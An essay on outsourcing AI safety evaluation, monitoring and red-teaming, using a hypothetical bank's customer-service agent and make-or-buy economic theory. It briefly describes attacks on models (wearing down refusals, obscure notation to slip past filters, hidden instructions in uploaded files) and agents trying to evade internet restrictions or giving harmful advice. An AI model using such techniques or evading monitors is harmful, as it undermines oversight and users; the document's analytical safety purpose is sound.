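# Outsourcing AI safety work and the loss of in-house safety competence

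## Safety work, the ways to source it, and what in-house competence consists of

AI safety work means testing AI systems, monitoring them in use, deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses, and analyzing the results to make decisions. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train AI models, need this work. So do deployers, which put models trained by others into their own products or operations, as a hospital or a bank might. Both can employ people to do the work, and both now buy some of it from outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the nonprofit METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the organizations that assess its models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes a quickly growing range of monitoring software available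 to deployers.

Outsourcing is paying an outside party for work that an organization needs and could in principle do itself. It is common and often sensible, since few firms can employ a specialist for every risk. But an organization that gives up a kind of technical work, or never takes it up, may become bad at instructing a supplier, judging its work, and noticing problems that nobody asked the supplier to look for.

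### Evaluation, monitoring and red-teaming

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. A developer might ask a new model questions about laboratory protocols to learn whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Writing the questions is the hard part. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in a report on third-party assessments that such a test may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of knowledge of the steps that hold a weapon-maker back.

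The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as inspecting systems while they run to find problems with their performance or safety. For example, a developer can monitor its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, as they write code on internal servers. Software flags an agent that tries to get around a restriction on internet access, and a person reviews the flag.

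Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. A developer's red team might wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation, or ask about a dangerous chemical in a notation that the safety filter does not recognize.

A deployer's versions of these tasks are more ordinary. A hypothetical bank, for example, wants to put a customer-service agent in its app to answer questions about fees and mortgages, look up accounts, block lost cards and refund small charges. The agent runs on a developer's model, which the bank pays to access. The vendor that built the chat software also offers a monitoring dashboard. The bank has a fraud department and an information-security team, but nobody there has tested a language model. Management must decide who will test the agent before launch and who will monitor it afterwards.

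To evaluate the agent, someone could write 400 customer questions, agree on the right answers with the mortgage and card departments, and count how often the agent quotes a wrong fee. To monitor it, someone could read a sample of conversations every week and track the refunds it grants. A red-teamer could pose as a customer's spouse and try to get the customer's balance, or upload a bank statement containing a hidden instruction to approve a refund.

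Rao and colleagues divide monitoring alone into six categories. Functionality monitoring would tell the bank whether the agent still quotes the right fees after the developer updates the model, and operational monitoring would show whether it stays up on payday. Human-factors monitoring covers how customers find using the agent, security monitoring covers attacks, and compliance monitoring covers the rules on complaints. The last category, large-scale impacts, would include a slow drift of poorer customers into expensive credit. A dashboard can count outages without the bank's help, but it can distinguish right mortgage answers from wrong ones only after somebody who knows the bank's mortgages has explained the difference. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report similarly complained that monitoring depends heavily on the particular use.

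The bank also cannot rely on the developer's tests alone. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding about a system in one setting should not carry over automatically to another workflow or group of users. Organizations that adopt AI therefore need tests in their own setting, but they rarely have the information from the developer that such tests require. This lack of information would limit what even an excellent in-house team could achieve at the bank.

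### Six ways to source the work

An organization can do all its safety work itself, outsource all of it, or choose one of several arrangements in between. These differ mainly in who does the work and who draws the conclusions.

| Form | Who does the work | Who draws the conclusions | In the bank's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house team | Employees | Employees | Staff write the 400 questions, attack the agent and read conversations |
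| Co-sourcing | Employees and outside specialists | Employees | Staff plan the tests and hire an attacker for the techniques they lack |
| Contracted specialist | The supplier's staff | Mostly the supplier, in a report | A security firm red-teams the agent for three weeks |
| Supplier's software tool | Software | Whoever reads the alerts, if anyone does | The vendor's dashboard scores every conversation |
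| Embedded evaluator | Outside assessors working inside a developer | The assessors | The developer hosts the assessors; the bank can read what they publish |
| Independent auditor | An outside auditor | The auditor, for a board, a regulator or the public | An auditor checks the bank's testing against its own policy |

The term co-sourcing comes from internal audit, the function that checks a company's controls and reports to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe co-sourcing as an arrangement in which the internal team keeps the planning, the method and the reporting lines while specialists carry out all or part of particular audits. They judge that it gives AI developers the best balance of independence, technical depth and information security because it combines the internal team's knowledge of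 the company with the specialists' skills, though it takes more coordination. They object to full outsourcing because outsiders don't know a company's systems and culture well enough to tell whether a control works in practice or only on paper. These conclusions rest on their own judgment, as they did not measure how the three arrangements perform.

Embedded evaluators are newer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The arrangements have since grown; Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argued that full independent auditing of leading developers, as it defines the term, did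 not yet exist, and that most outside evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers.

A coarser scale sorts evaluation by the evaluator's independence from the company. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, calls the work of a company's own testing teams first-party evaluation. Second-party evaluation is more independent, and one of his examples is OpenAI's red-teaming network. Third-party evaluation is the most independent, and journalists, researchers and ordinary users can contribute to it. Longpre wants all three because a company's testers probably do not speak every language its users speak. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, likewise argue that developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its developers never considered.

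Sources use these labels differently. Longpre also puts the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among second parties, while the Frontier Model Forum applies "third-party" to any outside assessor, including one hired to fill a gap in a developer's own team. So a reader can infer little from the label about whether the buyer still does any such work itself.

### Replacing the work or checking it

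Whether outside work replaces the organization's own work or adds to it matters more than the label. Outsourcing replaces the organization's own work with a supplier's. In independent assessment, the organization keeps doing the work and an outside party checks it for the benefit of others, such as the public, a board or a regulator.

The Frontier Model Forum's report draws nearly the same line. In confirmation, outsiders examine how a developer reached its conclusions, and in robustness testing, they test the same claims by other methods. The report separates both from supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra hands. It states that third-party assessments do not replace internal safety processes, but it also recommends supplementation as a way to get expertise "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain." These two statements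 are hard to reconcile. If a developer keeps no biosecurity team because it can hire one, the hired team has replaced in-house work, at least in biosecurity. That may still be the right choice, given how scarce biosecurity experts are.

The same contract can serve either purpose. Suppose two bank employees spend a month attacking the agent and find eleven weaknesses. The bank then hires a security firm to red-team the agent for three weeks and write a report. The firm finds ten weaknesses, seven of which the employees had already found. The bank now knows of fourteen, its staff have learned three new attacks, and they can judge the firm partly by the four weaknesses it missed. They can also roughly estimate how many remain. If the two searches were independent and every weakness were equally easy to find, the total would be about 11 × 10 / 7, or sixteen, which leaves two that nobody has found.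 Neither assumption ever holds exactly, and the true number is usually higher because some weaknesses are harder to find than others. Here the contract has worked as a check, and the board receives both lists.

Without the two employees, the outcome is different. A project manager who needs a test report before the launch date signs the same contract with the same firm. The firm finds its ten weaknesses and engineers fix them all, but the agent goes live with at least four more that nobody at the bank knows about. With only one list, there is no overlap to count, so nobody can estimate how many weaknesses remain.

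Independence is a separate matter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier developers, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that the company they assess neither own nor govern them, and that they have no other significant business with it and take no payment that depends on their findings. A firm that also sold the bank its dashboard would fail this standard, but a firm could meet every condition and still be the only party that had ever tested the agent. Laws that require outside scrutiny do not ensure in-house testing either. Illinois, as Charnock and colleagues note, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but how much the public learns from such an audit depends on how much competent in-house work there is to audit.

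### Four abilities, and what a contract can transfer

Deciding what the bank stands to lose requires a precise definition of competence. From here on, safety competence has four parts: specifying safety work, doing it, judging the results, and acting on them.

Doing transfers best. A specialist firm will probably attack the agent better than two bank employees would, having attacked dozens of others.

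Specifying means deciding which failures matter, where to look and what counts as a pass. Part of this can be outsourced too, since a supplier can bring a library of tests and knowledge of what went wrong elsewhere. The rest depends on facts about the bank. Its staff know that it changed its overdraft terms in spring and that many of its customers are elderly, but the supplier will learn this only if somebody mentions it. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A buyer who doesn't know what to monitor tends to accept whatever the product already measures.

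Judging the results of safety work is harder to outsource. A report with no serious findings may mean that the agent is sound, or that the testers had little time and little imagination. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common faults in safety reasoning. The report itself may not show which explanation is right. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on engineers who use AI to draft hazard analyses, points out that two tables of possible failures can look identical even if one came from careful exploration and the other from lightly edited machine output. The same must be true of suppliers' reports. The bank can hire a second firm to review the first, but if the two disagree, an employee has to choose between them.

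Acting on safety findings can hardly be outsourced at all. A contract can let software block a message that contains an account number. But the bank still has to decide whether to take the agent offline on the day before payday or tell the regulator about a leak, and someone has to understand the evidence well enough to decide in time. Even for embedded evaluators, who see far more than an ordinary contractor, Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee of the developer be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response.

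On this account, the bank could outsource doing the work and keep the other three in-house. Many companies that outsource intend to do this. The main question is whether they can, because people may learn to specify and judge safety work mainly by doing it.

Novel failures, which no existing test, alert or contract term describes, put the most strain on the arrangement. Suppose that after a model update the agent begins advising recently widowed customers to close their joint accounts at once, which stops the payments for their gas and electricity. Its tone is kind, it leaks no private data, and the dashboard shows no problem. The supplier has met its contract in full, but a bank employee who reads conversations every week and knows how the bank handles a death would probably notice the problem by the third such conversation.

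### Lost, never built, or gone with the staff

An organization can lack these abilities without having outsourced anything. The invented bank starts with none of them, which doesn't seem unusual. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), repeating figures from another source, reports that under half of organizations actively monitor their AI systems in production, and 9% of small firms do. One NIST workshop participant warned that organizations short of AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence." Buying the dashboard takes no skill away from a bank like this, but it may remove the reason to hire someone with these abilities.

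A lack of in-house competence need not be permanent. Gomez and colleagues cite the British bank Monzo to show that a company can change its sourcing as it grows. Between 2018 and 2024, Monzo moved its internal audit function from fully outsourced to co-sourced, and then to largely in-house. The example is not evidence that Monzo's audits improved.

Layoffs and resignations can also cause the same gap. If the bank's two red-teamers leave for better jobs, the bank loses much of its competence and then hires a security firm because of that loss. Anyone who looked at the bank only after they had gone would see a weak team and a large contract, and might easily blame the contract for the weakness. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies which replace experienced people with AI can keep up their output while losing the ability to diagnose novel failures, but it provides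 no measurements. This loss can also happen without an outside supplier, so evidence for it would not by itself be evidence about outsourcing.

Suppose an organization buys a piece of safety work instead of having its own staff do it. The question is whether, some years later, it is worse at specifying such work, judging the results, acting on them and noticing novel failures than it would otherwise have been. If so, how much does that depend on the kind of work and on what the organization kept for itself?

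No study found so far directly measures competence loss from outsourced AI safety work. Researchers could test for it by giving employees at a few dozen similar banks a supplier's report with errors planted in it and counting how many they catch. They could then repeat the exercise two years later, after some of the banks had outsourced their testing and others had not.

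## What make-or-buy theory predicts for safety work

The make-or-buy decision is the choice between doing a task in-house and paying another firm to do it. Economists' four main theories of this decision grew out of cases such as factories, sales forces and prisons, so applying them to AI safety work requires some inference. Three of them assume that a buyer cannot write down in advance everything it will want, and the fourth, the theory of multitask incentives, assumes that a buyer can only partly measure the work.

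### Why buying is usually cheaper

The economist Oliver Williamson, best known for explaining why firms keep work in-house, starts *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979) from a presumption in favor of buying. If contracts cost nothing to write and enforce, a firm should normally buy. A supplier works at a larger scale and can pool demand from many clients whose needs peak at different times. Buying also spares the firm the bureaucracy of another department.

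Red-teaming fits this argument well. The bank with the customer-service agent needs attackers for a few weeks before launch, again after a large model update, and hardly at all in between. Suppose 16 such banks each need an average of ten person-weeks of red-teaming a quarter, with a standard deviation of four. (These figures are invented, as are all the figures about the bank below.) A bank that staffs for a fairly busy quarter, one standard deviation above average, needs 14 person-weeks. For a supplier that serves all 16 banks, average demand is 160 person-weeks. If the banks' needs are independent, the standard deviation of that demand is only 16, because it grows with the square root of the number of clients. The supplier can therefore staff for an equally busy quarter with 176 person-weeks, or 11 per bank. Much of this advantage disappears if all 16 agents run on the same developer's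 model, since every bank would then need the supplier in the same week after an update.

Specialists are also scarce. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that even a simple set of test questions can require deep knowledge of virology or misinformation, and that private companies hold much of the expertise and data for evaluations. The bank could use someone who knows every current way of hiding an instruction in an uploaded document, but it could not keep that person busy all year.

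The best argument for buying may be the supplier's wider experience. A supplier that discovers a trick while testing one client's system can try it on another client's the next day, while an in-house team learns only from its own system and from what others publish. Even a failure the bank has never seen may be familiar to a supplier that has tested forty other agents.

### The costs of using a contract

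Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms employ people despite these advantages of buying because using the market has costs of its own. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate each contract. A long contract avoids repeated negotiation, but the longer the contract, the less the buyer knows in advance about what it will want. So the parties describe the service in general terms and the buyer directs the details later, which makes the relationship close to employment.

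Coase thought this mattered more for services than for commodities, whose main features a buyer can state in advance. A monitoring dashboard is fairly close to a commodity. Reading conversations and deciding which ones look wrong is a service that nobody can specify months in advance. Coase also explained that firms do not take everything in-house because managers make more mistakes as they direct more activities, and more dissimilar ones. A bank that manages red-teamers for the first time should therefore expect some management mistakes.

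Williamson made this idea more precise with two assumptions about people. The first, bounded rationality, is that people try to act rationally but cannot foresee everything, so complex contracts have gaps. The second, opportunism, is that some people will exploit those gaps, and a buyer cannot easily tell beforehand who they are. The best arrangement depends on how uncertain the work is, how often it recurs, and how much the parties must invest in things that are worth little outside their relationship. Economists call this last feature asset specificity. The assets may be machines or knowledge, such as a supplier's familiarity with the bank's overdraft terms or the shorthand its analysts develop with the bank's fraud department.

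Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, matches arrangements to kinds of transactions. The table applies his scheme to the bank.

| Investment specific to this buyer | Occasional work | Recurrent work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | Ordinary purchase, such as one run of a standard test | Ordinary purchase, such as a subscription to a general security filter |
| Some | Contract with an outside expert to settle disputes, such as a red-team exercise before launch | Long-term partnership, such as monitoring software adapted to the bank's products |
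| Very high | Contract with an outside expert to settle disputes, such as a one-time rebuild of the bank's tests | In-house work, such as weekly reading of conversations by someone who knows the bank |

In building contracts, the outside expert is often an architect. A red-teaming contract could similarly have an independent engineer decide whether a weakness is serious enough for a second round of tests.

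On this theory, the main advantage of in-house work is that a manager can change it by giving an instruction. After a model update, the bank's manager can tell an employee to leave the mortgage questions for a week and read conversations with bereaved customers. A supplier has to agree to the change and may ask for more money. Williamson expects buyers and suppliers to adjust quantities fairly easily, because neither has much reason to doubt the other's request, whereas every change in price benefits one side at the other's expense. By extension, the bank should have little trouble buying another thousand checks of an existing kind. A new kind of check is likely to cause more argument, because the parties have no agreed price for it.

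Uncertainty makes little difference to standardized work, since buyer and supplier can each go elsewhere. Where the supplier has learned a lot about one buyer, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for doing the work in-house. Williamson adds that uncertainty usually falls as an industry matures, which makes buying more practical. For AI agents that can change with every model update, this suggests keeping more of the work in-house now than in ten years. But rapid change also makes the bank's own specialists out of date faster, which favors a supplier that sees many systems. The theory doesn't include a way for a bank to weigh these two effects.

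Williamson (2009) summarizes the theory in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. Simple contracts usually work well for generic assets, but the advantage shifts to in-house production as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other. Critics have complained that one can justify almost any arrangement by imagining a suitable transaction cost. Williamson takes the complaint seriously and responds by naming features that an observer can check. For example, a bank can ask before signing how much a replacement supplier would have to relearn.

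### Lock-in and the price at renewal

Much of this dependence develops after the parties sign. Several suppliers may compete for the first contract, but Williamson observes that the winner's investments soon turn the relationship into a bilateral monopoly, in which buyer and supplier would each do worse with anyone else. The buyer is then locked in, meaning that leaving has become costly. The supplier can exploit this by demanding better terms, which economists call hold-up.

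Suppose testing and monitoring the agent in-house would cost the bank $2.0 million a year. A supplier offers to do it for $1.2 million a year, and the bank signs a three-year contract. By the end, the supplier has connected its software to the bank's app, written tests for the bank's products and labeled thousands of conversations as acceptable or faulty. A rival also charges $1.2 million a year, but switching would cost the bank a one-time $1.5 million for new connections, new tests and several months of running both systems side by side.

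Over a second three-year contract, the rival would therefore cost the bank 3 × 1.2 + 1.5 = $5.1 million, or $1.7 million a year. The current supplier can charge up to $1.7 million a year before the bank gains by switching. At that price, the bank's annual saving falls from $0.8 million to $0.3 million.

The supplier may not get all of the extra $0.5 million, since it would also lose if the relationship ended. If the two sides split the difference, the price is $1.45 million. The bank could also have negotiated a renewal price at the start, while suppliers were still competing for its business. This would protect it against a higher price for the work listed in the contract, but not for work the contract omits. Suppliers that expect a profit at renewal may also bid less for the first contract, which would offset some of the bank's extra cost later.

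Even if the supplier charges the full $1.7 million, the bank saves $3.3 million over the six years, so with these figures lock-in alone does not make outsourcing a mistake. The switching cost would have to reach $2.4 million before the renewal price equaled the cost of in-house work. The bank can also reduce the switching cost by owning the test questions, answers and labeled conversations and making sure it can give them to a rival supplier. Switching might then cost $0.6 million instead of $1.5 million. The highest renewal price would fall to $1.4 million, and the bank would still save $0.6 million a year.

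### Who should own the tests

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that the transaction-cost account does not explain why a self-interested supplier who exploits a vague contract would stop doing so after becoming an employee. To explain what changes, they defined a firm as the assets it owns. A contract can assign particular rights over an asset, and the owner keeps all the others, which Grossman and Hart call residual rights. Their simplest example is a publisher that has paid a printer for a certain number of books and then wants more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

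In safety work, the equivalent of the printing press is a set of test questions, a store of conversation logs or the software that runs the tests. Suppose a customer complains, and the bank wants to repeat last spring's questions on the updated agent. If the supplier owns the questions and the contract covers only monthly reports, the supplier decides whether to repeat them and at what price. Outside evaluators are in a similar position because the developer owns the model. If an evaluator realizes in the second week that the work requires a version without safety filters, they need the developer's consent unless the agreement already grants that access.

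Grossman and Hart assume that the parties will eventually agree on a sensible course. But the owner gets more of the gain, and both sides foresee this, so ownership affects how much each invests beforehand. Hart and Moore (1990) illustrate this with a yacht in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, skipper and tycoon split the 240 three ways. The chef's share is 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace and gets no share. The chef then gets half, or 120, which is enough to make learning the cuisine worthwhile.

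Here the chef corresponds to an analyst who could spend several months learning the bank's mortgage rules, the skipper to the analyst's employer, and the tycoon to the bank. The analyst has more reason to learn the rules if the bank owns the logs and tests that the work requires. Hart and Moore also point out that an owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a client can only drop the whole supplier. If one of the supplier's five analysts is careless, the bank can complain but cannot itself replace that analyst.

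If the bank demanded the rights to the supplier's general library of attacks, the supplier would have less reason to improve it, and the library is valuable mainly because it draws on many clients. The theory therefore suggests that the bank should own the tests and logs that concern its own agent, and the supplier should own its general library and tools. Hart and Moore add that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, so a bank should not hold the test questions while its supplier holds the answers. The theory concerns who controls the assets, so a bank could follow all this advice and still have no employee who can test an agent.

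### Paying for work that a buyer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain a different problem, which arises even if the parties can enforce every term of the contract. Much work combines tasks that a buyer can measure with tasks that it cannot, and paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are maddening. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the bonus would lead the builder to give less attention to detail, which nobody can measure.

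Suppose a red-teamer divides their time between searching for unfamiliar failures and running known attacks, and the fee is a fixed sum plus a rate for each attack completed. The red-teamer finds both kinds of work equally tiring, so apart from pay they care only about the total hours. Any rate above zero makes an extra hour of known attacks earn more than an extra hour of searching, so they stop searching. If the exercise is worthless without some searching, the best rate is zero. This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for fixed pay and don't mind being told how to divide it, which seems about right for most salaried engineers.

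Some evidence from the electronics industry supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on companies that sold through their own staff in some districts and through independent agents in others. The best predictor of using employees was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Most of the variables from Williamson's theory, such as specific training, had no significant effect, but confidential information did. A bank's conversation logs contain a lot of confidential information.

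Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that a firm should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The bank could pay a supplier per run to repeat its 400 evaluation questions after every update, and pay an employee a salary to read conversations and look for anything odd. For monitoring, it should avoid paying analysts for each alert they close, because the quickest way to close an alert is to decide that it was false. Using employees does not remove the problem, because an in-house red team with a quota of ten findings a month will probably meet it with mostly easy ones.

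### Savings that damage quality

The last theory concerns a supplier's incentive to save money in ways the contract does not forbid. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny developed it in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) to explain when governments should contract out services such as prisons. A prison contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards and still fulfill the contract. Similarly, a supplier that has promised three weeks of red-teaming can send a junior tester or reuse another client's script.

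In their model, whoever provides the service chooses two amounts of effort, measured in dollars. Effort e goes into cutting costs, and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to the buyer, B, and the provider's cost, C, are

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. Effort e saves c(e) but does b(e) of damage to quality, while effort i improves quality, for a gain of β(i) after its own costs. The contract cannot specify either kind of effort. A contractor can introduce a saving without asking but must negotiate for extra pay for improving quality, and the two sides split that gain equally. An employee needs the owner's approval for both. The owner could replace the employee but would then lose a share λ of the idea's value, where λ is between 0 and 1.

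The provider adds effort until spending one more dollar on effort brings in exactly one dollar. In the table, a prime marks the gain or damage from one more dollar of effort.

| Who decides | Effort to cut costs, e | Effort to improve quality, i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides, for their joint benefit | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

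The contractor's first equation omits the damage b′, so a contractor cuts costs too much. A contractor also invests too little in quality, because it receives only half of the gain. An employee takes the damage into account but does too little to cut costs or improve quality, since λ/2 is at most one half. Costs are therefore always lower with a contractor, while quality may be higher or lower.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance shifts. Let the saving be 2√e and the quality gain 2√i, both in units of $100,000, and let λ be 0.8. Suppose each dollar saved lowers quality by a fixed amount. This is simpler than the original model, where the damage does not slow down as effort grows.

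| Quality lost per dollar saved | Joint gain with a contractor | Joint gain with an employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $155,000 | $116,000 |
| $0.50 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| $0.80 | $15,000 | $67,000 |

With these numbers, in-house work becomes the better choice once a dollar of savings destroys about 46 cents of quality.

Under this model, a fixed evaluation is a good candidate for outsourcing. If the contract lists 400 questions and the agreed answers, a supplier can't cut costs much without breaching it. Reading conversations is better suited to in-house work, because a tired or hurried reader costs less but misses more, and a contract can't easily forbid hurrying. Red-teaming is harder to place. Cheap red-teaming can be nearly useless, which is a reason to use employees, but good red-teaming depends on new ideas, and in this model a contractor has at least as strong an incentive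 as an employee to produce them. Hart and colleagues find in-house work clearly better only if cost-cutting does serious damage and either new ideas matter little or employees have nearly as much incentive as contractors to develop them.

Hart and colleagues also assume that both sides can see the quality of the work, even though they could not prove it in court. A bank often cannot see it, because a missed failure leaves no trace in a report. This is a problem for both outsourced and in-house work. A contractor with a better method cannot charge more for it unless the bank can tell it is better, and a manager who does not understand the work will approve an employee's harmful shortcut. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, interpreting an evaluation can also require detailed knowledge of how its developers built it.

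Competition helps only where buyers can judge what they are getting. Hart and colleagues show that a private supplier has exactly the right incentives if buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of it. They think the assumption that buyers can judge quality is plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care, and red-team reports seem closer to health care in this respect.

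### Paying for failures that nobody listed

A bank might try to solve these problems with a clause that requires its supplier to find every serious failure, including kinds the contract does not list. No honest supplier could promise that. A clause requiring reasonable effort is easier to accept, but a court could check little more than the hours worked. The bank could instead demand compensation for each failure the supplier misses. Someone would then have to decide whether the failure existed during the test or was introduced by a later model update, and whether a competent tester would have found it. A careful supplier would refuse such a clause or charge heavily for it.

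In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties cannot describe the right action in advance, but they can agree on it once circumstances become clear. This works for a second print run, which can be negotiated when the need arises. But if a bank's AI agent has been telling widowed customers to close their joint accounts, the bank discovers the problem when a customer's gas payment fails, which is too late to buy the warning it needed.

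The prospect of renewal may make a supplier do good work even without a clause, but mainly if the bank can check that work. Suppose that skimping saves the supplier $200,000 and that losing the renewal would cost it $600,000 in profit. Skimping is then profitable unless the bank has more than a one-in-three chance of noticing and leaving. A bank with no testers of its own might have a one-in-ten chance, which makes the supplier's expected loss only $60,000. If two bank employees also attack the agent and compare their findings with the supplier's, the chance might rise to one in two and the expected loss to $300,000, which is more than the supplier saves by skimping. Lock-in weakens the threat of leaving, since a bank that would have to spend $1.5 million to switch will tolerate a lot of poor work first.

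Repeat business can reward evaluators for being lenient. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies may produce favorable assessments to keep their customers. A project manager who wants a report without serious findings before launch may prefer a lenient supplier to a thorough one.

Reputation among other clients has a similar weakness. Those clients have to hear about missed failures, and a bank embarrassed by one has little reason to publish the details. In a footnote, Grossman and Hart add that reputation helps people keep unwritten promises within a firm as well as between firms, so it gives no particular reason to prefer one arrangement over the other.

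Bounties, which pay anyone who demonstrates a new weakness, are a better answer. They avoid much of the contracting problem because a failure that nobody could describe beforehand may be easy to verify once someone has shown it. This can work well for red-teaming. An outsider who tricks the agent into revealing a balance can send the bank the conversation and collect the bounty.

Bounties work less well for monitoring. A slow drift of poorer customers into expensive credit shows up only across thousands of conversations, which outsiders cannot see. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not discuss bounties, but their argument applies. Paying per finding favors failures that are quick to find and easy to demonstrate, and it gives no reward for a careful search that finds no fault, although the bank would benefit from knowing that somebody had looked. Their advice on dividing jobs suggests offering bounties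 to outsiders who do no other work for the bank, rather than to a supplier that is also supposed to search slowly. The bank still needs someone who can tell a serious finding from a trivial one and set the price.

### The buyer's ability

In all these calculations, the bank is as capable at the end of the contract as at the start. Grossman and Hart, like Hart and colleagues, assume both sides have the same understanding of what is happening once the work is under way. Hart and Moore let people acquire skills and sketch an extension to learning by doing, but in their main model a person chooses only once how much to invest in a skill, and nobody gets worse at judging a supplier's work by not doing that work for years.

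Williamson comes closest to the missing point. He quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that a craft disappears if people stop practicing it for a generation. Polanyi had also watched a Hungarian factory fail for a year to make one flawless light bulb on a machine that worked well in Germany. Williamson uses these examples to explain why a practiced supplier is hard to replace, but they apply equally to a buyer that has stopped practicing.

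If the bank's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, declines while the supplier does the testing, several of the invented figures change. Returning to in-house work would at first cost more than $2.0 million a year, because the bank would have to find and train people, and this would weaken its position in renewal negotiations. The supplier would also know that the bank's chance of noticing skimped work had fallen, perhaps from one in two to one in ten.

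## How competence is built and lost

We assumed that the bank's chance of catching a careless supplier fell from one in two to one in ten. Whether anything like this happens depends on how an organization learns to judge outside work and how fast it loses that ability without practice.

### Learning from outsiders

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows. They begin with evidence about individuals. Students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood the underlying concepts. But if people stop practicing one kind of problem before they have reliably learned it, little carries over to the next kind.

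The idea grew out of a model in their earlier paper, *Innovation and Learning* (1989). Economists had usually treated a firm's research as a way of producing inventions. Cohen and Levinthal gave it a second function, which is to let the firm learn from other people's research. In slightly simplified notation, the knowledge z that a firm gains is

z = M + γ(θR + T)

M is the firm's own research, R is its competitors' research, and θ is the share of R that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The absorptive capacity γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M at a decreasing rate. A firm with a γ of zero learns nothing from others, however much they publish.

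Suppose, with invented figures, that each tester's work for a year gives the bank 10 units of knowledge about how AI agents fail, and that another 60 units are available from other banks, researchers and suppliers. The bank can absorb a share γ of that outside knowledge, where γ = n/(n + 1) and n is the number of testers. With no testers, the bank learns nothing. With one, γ is one half and the bank gains 10 + 30 = 40 units. With two, γ is two thirds and the bank gains 20 + 40 = 60. Three quarters of what the first tester adds comes from outside, and a manager who compared the tester's salary only with the price of the tests they run would overlook this gain. A real bank's γ would be above zero even without testers, because its fraud investigators already know a good deal about deception.

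In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is hard to learn, which they expect in fields that move fast, build heavily on earlier findings, or have little of their knowledge written down. AI safety testing seems to meet all three conditions. But they expect a firm's own research to matter less when the outside knowledge already fits its needs, and they give contract research labs and suppliers as sources of such knowledge. A red-team report about the bank's own agent is easier to use than an academic paper about language models in general. Under this theory, the bank therefore has a strong reason to employ testers if it wants to keep up with the field, and a weaker one if it only wants to understand its supplier's report.

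Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. They could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they asked whether firms spent more on research where learning was harder. Spending did rise more with the importance of basic sciences, whose findings are seldom aimed at a particular firm, than with the importance of applied ones. Computer science was an exception, an applied field whose effect on spending was more like that of a basic science, and they suggest its fast pace was the reason. Firms also did more in-house research where universities were an important source of knowledge than where equipment suppliers were. These spending patterns fit the theory, but nobody measured whether the firms that spent more also became better judges of outside work.

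A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. This is the most worrying part of their theory for a bank that stops testing. The firm no longer understands the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to return. Returning also takes more investment, because each stage of learning builds on the one before. When electronic calculators replaced electromechanical ones, some manufacturers left the industry. Cohen and Levinthal point out that a firm can become locked out even if it always acts rationally, since it needs some absorptive capacity to know what absorptive capacity is worth.

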